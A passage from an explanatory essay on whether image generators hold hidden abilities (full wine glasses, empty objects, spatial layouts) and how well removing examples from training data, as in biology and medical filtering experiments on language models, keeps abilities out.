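The gains on the researchers' own prompts are probably overstated. The pipeline that generated the training prompts also generated half of the test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini both selected the training pictures and scored the results. The average gain was 25 points when scored by GPT-4o-mini but 17 when scored by VQAScore, a different automatic judge.

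Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained only on pictures it had generated, so it must have been able to draw empty tables at least some of the time. The wording of the captions seems to have mattered more than the pictures. The model's score rose from 38% to only 42% without reworded captions, but to 54% with them. This looks like a case where the model had an ability that prompts often failed to elicit. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, though, the rewording added only two points to a score that had already reached 52%.

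FLUX.1-dev had the largest gain, but its training pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and may have taught it something new. Its improvement is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden ability.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 12,000 examples from a photograph collection and, separately, on frames from videos. Its score fell slightly, to 35% and 36% respectively. They attribute this to the pictures, few of which clearly showed an empty object.

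Two further tests show how narrowly the training generalized. On 100 kinds of object missing from the training set, Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved only from 13% to 20%. (The paper's introduction reports a 24.6-point gain on unseen objects, but that is the average gain on the 200 prompts.) On prompts for full objects, such as a tumbler full of water, its score went from 40% to 39%. Chen and colleagues welcome this result because training didn't damage the model's ability to draw full objects, but it also means that training on emptiness didn't measurably improve that ability.

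### A full wine glass without photographs

Rapidata, a company that sells human judgments of data, tried something similar with wine in *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, which is undated but cites a paper from July 2025. Stable Diffusion drew pairs of pictures for the prompt "completely full wine glass", and a judge chose the better one. A training method called D3PO then made the model more likely to draw pictures like the preferred one. This went on for 100 rounds of 128 pairs, without using any photograph of a full glass.

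Fullness was only the fourth of five criteria for choosing a picture. The picture also had to show exactly one glass, from the side, with a proper stem and the whole bowl in view, because Stable Diffusion often got these wrong. The last criterion was that the liquid should be wine.

Rapidata ran the experiment once with its own human annotators and once with GPT-4o as the judge, and reports that both versions came to draw fuller glasses. People preferred the pictures from the version trained on human choices, partly because GPT-4o often failed to notice when the bowl of a glass ran off the edge of the picture. Rapidata has an obvious interest in its annotators doing better than GPT-4o. Its claim about fullness doesn't depend on that comparison, but the evidence for it is a set of sample pictures, and Rapidata gives no figure for how often either version drew a full glass.

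One of Rapidata's side experiments may be more revealing. After training with a related method, DDPO, the model drew wine glasses full to the brim, but with something that looked like beer. This fits the suspicion that models learn what a full glass looks like from images of other drinks.

### Did the model have the ability all along?

Rapidata's model trained only on pictures that it had drawn itself. This doesn't show that it could draw a full wine glass from the start, because after the first round the pictures came from a model that training had already changed.

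Suppose, for illustration, that the glasses a model draws are 50% full on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If fullness follows a bell curve, a glass that is at least 90% full turns up about once in 30,000 pictures, so the 256 pictures of the first round would almost certainly not include one. Choosing the fuller of two glasses raises the average by 10/√π, or about 5.6 points. If the model's average rose by that full amount each round and its pictures stayed as varied, the average would pass 90% after eight rounds. For this to work, the original model needs only some variation in how full its glasses are.

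The assumption about variety is generous, since reward training usually makes a model's pictures more alike. But it can also lead a model to draw things it didn't draw before. Zhang and Liu measured this with the reward-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Bhatnagar studied. They generated 32 pictures for each of GenEval's prompts, none of which had been used in the training. The table shows how often a single picture was right, and the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 was right.

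| Skill | One picture, before | One picture, after | Any of 32, before | Any of 32, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 96% | 97% |
| Colours on two objects | 37% | 79% | 90% | 98% |
| Position | 16% | 94% | 69% | 100% |

For the first four skills, the original model could already solve almost every prompt, and training made it succeed more often. Generating one picture with the trained version gave the same chance of a correct result as generating four to ten with the original.

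For position, however, the original model never solved 31 of the 100 prompts in 32 attempts, and it still failed on 11 of those after 128. The trained version solved the 31 prompts 93% of the time, about as often as it solved the prompts that the original had sometimes got right. Zhang and Liu scored the pictures with the same kind of checker that had provided the training rewards, which might exaggerate the gain, but people saw the same pattern in Bhatnagar's study. They judged at least one of eight pictures from the original to be correct for only 52% of position prompts, while a single picture from the trained version was correct for 92%.

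Zhang and Liu attribute this to all prompts sharing the same parameters. If the words "left of" have little effect on the original model's images, training on its occasional successes with some pairs of objects can strengthen their effect for other pairs, including ones it has never arranged correctly. They didn't test this mechanism directly.

It's debatable whether training gave the model a new ability. On the 31 prompts, when the original model drew both objects, it arranged them as requested only 5% of the time. But it probably had no trouble drawing a cup beside an umbrella once the layout was settled. On 33 prompts where training had helped a lot, Bhatnagar let the trained version do the first 8 of 40 denoising steps and the original do the rest, which kept 89% of the gain. So the original lacked the ability to turn the request into a layout, but could do most of the drawing.

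The model's improvement also depended partly on which objects it was trained on. Zhang and Liu trained another copy on position prompts alone, using 60 of the 80 kinds of object. After 78,000 pictures, it succeeded in 45% of attempts at previously unsolved prompts when both objects had appeared in this training, but only 14% when neither had. Another 17,000 pictures changed little. These results come from a single training run with 13 to 17 such prompts in each group, and Zhang and Liu don't know whether more training would close the gap.

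## Can one predict which abilities stay out when their examples are removed?

Data filtering means removing examples of a subject from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam removed explicit content and sensitive personal information from its training text and plan to add filters for individual kinds of harm.

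Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can also suppress a subject after training, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of further training can usually undo this. The suppressed knowledge is still in the model, like the hidden abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach, whereas a model that never learned the subject would have nothing to recover.

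Filtering therefore relies on the prediction that a model will lack abilities that have no examples in its training data. This is often wrong for image generators, since even small diffusion models can draw pairings of colour and shape that they never trained on. A better prediction has to consider which examples remain after the removal.

### What remains after a removal

Suppose a developer removes every picture of a zebra from the training data. Horses and stripes remain, so a user could still ask for a white horse with black stripes and get something close. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove pictures of horses, donkeys and perhaps other striped animals. The remaining pictures would then not determine what a zebra looks like, so the model should be unable to draw one.

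If the developer instead removes pictures of cats on skateboards, the training data still contains cats and skateboards separately. The model will probably be able to draw a cat on a skateboard if the remaining pictures show cats on many other things and skateboards with many other riders. It may fail on a combination if one part nearly always appears the same way in the training data, as wine glasses nearly always appear moderately full.

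A developer can also cut off one end of a range, for example by removing every circle with a radius above 20 pixels. The models of Sethi and colleagues reached sizes about four pixels above the largest in training and about two below the smallest. So after this removal, a model should still be able to draw a circle with a radius of 22 pixels, but not one of 30.

However, the data alone doesn't determine how far beyond its training range a model still works. When Sethi and colleagues changed how the network received the requested value, accuracy beyond the training range rose from 30% to 62% for position and from 53% to 73% for count, but fell from 52% to 31% for size. The outcome can also vary from one training run to the next. Someone who knew only which examples the developer had removed could predict that the model would fail far outside the range, but not where the failures would begin.

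Removing values from the middle of a range achieves much less, because the same models filled in nearly all the missing sizes.

### A forecast for purple triangles

Suppose a developer wants a model that can't draw purple triangles, one of the 32 pairings of four shapes and eight colours. The table gives forecasts for several removals, based on Sethi and colleagues' finding that accuracy on missing pairings rose with the number of colours per shape.

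| What the developer removes | Pairings left | Colours left for triangles | Average colours per shape | Forecast for purple triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the purple triangles | 31 | 7 | 7.75 | Nearly always correct |
| All triangles except two colours | 26 | 2 | 6.5 | About 40%, or nearly always correct |
| Six of the eight colours from each shape | 8 | 2 | 2 | About 40% |
| All triangles | 24 | 0 | 6 | Not drawn |

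Removing only the purple triangles should have almost no effect, because triangles still appear in seven colours and purple still appears on three shapes. In the experiments, an average of six colours per shape was enough.

If triangles appear in only two colours, the forecast is about 40%, assuming that only the triangle's own colours matter. But the experiments used the average number of colours across all the shapes. Here the other three shapes keep all eight colours, so the average is 6.5, which predicts success. The experiments can't show which count to use, because their random selections reduced the colours of all the shapes at once.

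I expect a score above 40% in the triangle example, because purple still appears on three shapes. In one of the two set-ups that scored about 40%, the model trained on only eight pairings, which had to include all eight colours. Each colour therefore appeared on only one shape, and the model could not tell whether the colour's label also implied that shape. However, Okawa and colleagues' model, which had seen small objects only as triangles, kept drawing small triangles when asked for small circles. Unevenly distributed gaps in the training examples can therefore reduce accuracy more than the average suggests.

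Another set of runs makes the 40% forecast for shapes with two or three colours look even less certain. Sethi and colleagues trained models on 11 of the 32 pairings, an average of 2.75 colours per shape. On the missing pairings, these models got the shape right 93% of the time and the colour right 95% of the time. Even if no picture had both errors, about 88% of the pictures would have both the shape and the colour right. The models trained on fewer images, about 3,400 in total, so a larger training set doesn't explain their success.

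The prediction that a model won't generate purple triangles is safest when all triangles are removed from its training data. Sethi and colleagues didn't test this, but their models received each shape as a bare label, and a model couldn't learn what a label means if it never occurred in training. The model would also lose seven harmless kinds of triangle. A model that receives text might still generate a purple triangle if a user asked for "a purple shape with three straight sides".

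### Why nobody can draw up such a grid for the web

The grid works because someone chose its rows and columns. A web photograph of a triangular road sign also shows a pole, a wet street and particular lighting. Sethi and colleagues note that so many factors vary at once in real collections that it is hard to trace a model's behaviour to any of them. People would also disagree about what belongs in each cell, for example whether a maroon sign counts as purple.

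Even with an agreed list of concepts, someone would have to count each concept's partners in the training images. Captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so searching them for "purple" and "triangle" would miss most purple triangles. The number of partners a concept needs also varies with the kind of pairing, even in the small models.

A filter that misses only a small share of pictures can still leave enough for a model to learn from. If a celebrity appears in 100,000 pictures and a filter catches 99% of them, 1,000 remain, more than the few hundred at which some versions of Stable Diffusion began to produce recognisable likenesses.

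Language models offer a real example of leftovers. In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which contained short French passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the model still picked up some basic French. (Radford was one of the GPT-2 researchers.) Someone who knew only that the documents were in English would have predicted that the model would learn no French.

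Experiments could replace the missing grid, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. It lists the relation between a dataset's contents and a model's behaviour among the subjects that still need research.

### Tests on models that handle images

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) concluded that current filters offer limited protection when a model's weights are private and none when they are public, and that they also make the model less general.

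Nichol and colleagues removed pictures of people from the training data of an earlier image generator, and then could not get it to draw people at all. This is the closest example among image generators to removing a whole subject, and the model lost the ability, as one would simply predict. But a generator that cannot draw people is of little use to most customers.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, instead removed the link between a picture and its name. They worked with vision-language models, which don't generate images. Developers often build such a model by joining a vision network to a language model and training the connection on captioned pictures.

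The researchers picked a few everyday concepts, such as pizza, umbrellas and toothbrushes, that the vision network and the language model had each already learned. They then removed those concepts from the captioned pictures. If learning them separately were enough, the combined model should still have named a pizza correctly when shown a picture of one. The table shows how often it did.

| Model | Concepts removed from captioned pictures | Full dataset |
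|---|---|---|
| Small model that matches pictures with text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small model that writes captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Model with 7 billion parameters that writes descriptions | 21.5% | 87.3% |

So removing examples can keep an ability out even though both of its parts remain, if every example connecting them is removed too. In the purple-triangle case, the model can still learn what each label means from other purple things and other triangles. In this test, by contrast, no captioned picture showed what "pizza" looks like. The clock failures look similar.

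The scores understate what the larger model could do, because a description counted as correct only if it contained the concept's name. When shown a pizza, the 7-billion-parameter model described a large, round pie with a crust and a filling, which is a decent description but counted as a failure. Removing the captions impaired the model's ability to name the concept more than its ability to see it.

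Some of the successes may also have come from context. In one example, the model correctly mentioned a toothbrush on a bathroom sink, where a language model would be likely to predict one. Gideoni and colleagues argue that pictures and text contain different information, so larger models alone won't necessarily close the gap. They haven't shown that a better match between the two would prevent these failures.

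### Removing knowledge from language models

The best direct tests of filtering come from language models, because researchers there have trained several copies from scratch and changed only the filter.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the text came from the web, and the last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific and instructional material. They wanted to keep the models from learning specialised biology, which they used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained one model on all the text and others on filtered versions with the same total number of tokens.

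The filter had two stages. The first cleared every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of key terms, which was more than 90% of the collection. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then judged the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strong version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage had not cleared, 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of the final part. A weaker version used the second stage for the final part and removed 5.0% of it.

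It was hard to measure what the models didn't know, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the usual multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%. The researchers had stopped at a training length that took the unfiltered model to about 50%, only slightly higher. They therefore made two stricter tests. One dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The other had 1,076 questions and scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

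On the second of these tests, the filtered models scored at about chance level. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple choice, though by a smaller margin, and showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The filtered models resisted further training on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models whose developers had suppressed that knowledge after training. This suggests the knowledge was missing and not just hidden.

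But when O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. They lacked the facts but still had the general ability to read and use them. A model with a search tool could therefore make up for much of what a filter removed, although the researchers point out that a person could do the same search without a model.

Rathi and Radford filtered at a finer scale, token by token. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for separating dangerous knowledge from related useful knowledge. A classifier marked each token as medical or not, so a document about cheese could lose a sentence on food poisoning and keep the rest. In the most effective version, they replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker and didn't train the model to predict them. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion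 parameters.

The researchers measured the effect by how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on medical text. The factor was over 7,000 for the largest model with token filtering, and about 30 when whole documents were removed. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, and about the same on other subjects. It used medical words in its free-form answers, but usually wrongly, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

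This result is surprising if close relatives are what matter, because biology is closely related to medicine. The difference seems to be that biology doesn't determine the missing facts. Someone who knows purple and triangles can work out what a purple triangle looks like, but knowing about cells isn't enough to work out a particular drug's name or usual dose. When the removed facts are arbitrary in this way, the model will lack them even if related material remains.

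Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, because the unfiltered models improved on medicine faster than the filtered ones. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models trained on protein sequences and called filtering "moderately effective". Removing a broad family of proteins, with or without its close relatives, lowered performance on that family but barely changed performance on other proteins.

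When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Removing tokens more aggressively partly made up for a poor classifier, but it also reduced the models' ability in subjects the researchers wanted to keep. The method in Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training the model to get worse at medical text at intervals during pretraining. At a billion parameters, a model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

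### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering training data seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when it targets broad domains of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours. They add that researchers don't yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the abilities that emerge.

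O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. One explanation is that a model has to know what toxic text is before it can learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which don't need precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources.

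They offer this as a hypothesis, and no experiment has varied precision alone, but it fits the three removals. An insult combines ordinary words with an ordinary intention, and both remain in any usable training set, so removing insults is more like removing purple triangles than removing medicine.

Rathi and Radford also note that their classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, which isn't quite the same as text that improves a model's medical ability. Some harmless-looking passages might improve that ability a lot, and a filter based on subject would let them through.

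### Can a model work out a fact that nobody told it?

Even a filter that removes every explicit statement of a fact might leave clues to it in other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can put such clues together during training.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on distances between known cities and unnamed ones, such as "City 50337". Each distance places the unnamed city on a circle around a known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third picks out one of them, so a few distances together locate the city. No single training example gave the location, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed one.

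After the model had seen about 5,000 examples for each of five cities, the researchers asked it which city the code stood for, without including any of the distances in the prompt. It named the right one, such as Paris, 56% of the time. It also put 57% of its probability on the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The model had combined distances from many separate examples with geographical information from its earlier training.

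Four other tasks gave similar but uneven results. The model could often write down a simple function such as x + 14 from pairs of inputs and outputs, but it struggled with more complicated ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers ran on both.

This looks like limited evidence against filtering, because the experiment differs from a real removal in two ways. The model already knew about Paris and lacked only the connection between Paris and a code. The clues were also unusually concentrated, with thousands of examples about each unknown city and no irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that matter for safety, but noted that ordinary training data is more varied, which might make such inferences easier.

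Newer models may have improved. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on the names and habits of invented chatbots, without any sample conversations. When they later showed it typical replies, it could name at least one of the chatbots that would give them. But both studies tested models that OpenAI has since replaced, and neither removed a subject from the original training data.

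*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether a model can develop unsafe abilities from harmless data that passed a filter, and whether larger models need stricter filters. It adds that a predictive theory of emergent abilities that works for the most advanced models "remains elusive".

### Do the image failures give false comfort?

Several failures of image generators went away quickly, so they are weaker evidence for filtering training data than they seem. Models that had seen few or no full wine glasses couldn't draw one, which seems to suggest that a model that has never read about a dangerous subject shouldn't be able to help with it. But ChatGPT could fill the glass within weeks of the video that made the failure famous, and by October 2026 a few models drew clock times reliably. Anyone who had treated those failures as lasting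 limits would have been wrong within one or two model generations.

The usual reply is that lacking knowledge is different from never having seen two familiar things together. A full wine glass is a new combination of familiar parts, but a model cannot work out the result of a laboratory test that was missing from its training data just by combining what it learned. The experiments with medicine and biology support this, since the models in them trained on plenty of related text and still failed.

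I find the reply convincing for large bodies of arbitrary facts. It doesn't count against the reply that the image failures disappeared, because nobody was trying to stop the generators from drawing full wine glasses. OpenAI may have added pictures or better captions, which a developer who filters out a subject won't do.

The original failures were never good evidence for filtering. Most didn't involve removed examples, since the web has plenty of clocks and probably enough left-handed writers. In those cases the models lacked a connection between words and pictures, which developers can supply without adding new subject matter.

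Removing examples is less likely to keep out an ability that depends on combining things. Writing a persuasive lie takes ordinary language and knowledge of people, so removing examples of persuasive lies leaves all the parts in place. Much practical expertise combines facts that have to come from somewhere with steps that a good reasoner could work out. A stronger model needs fewer of the steps spelled out, and a search tool can supply some of the facts.

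It is also uncertain whether these results hold for larger models. Filtering became more effective as models grew in Rathi and Radford's tests, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

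None of these language experiments removed only the examples that combine two concepts while leaving each concept well represented. In a harmless version, researchers could remove every document that mentions both chess and cooking, train models of several sizes on the rest, and ask each one for a recipe for biscuits shaped like chess pieces. I expect even a fairly small model would manage it.
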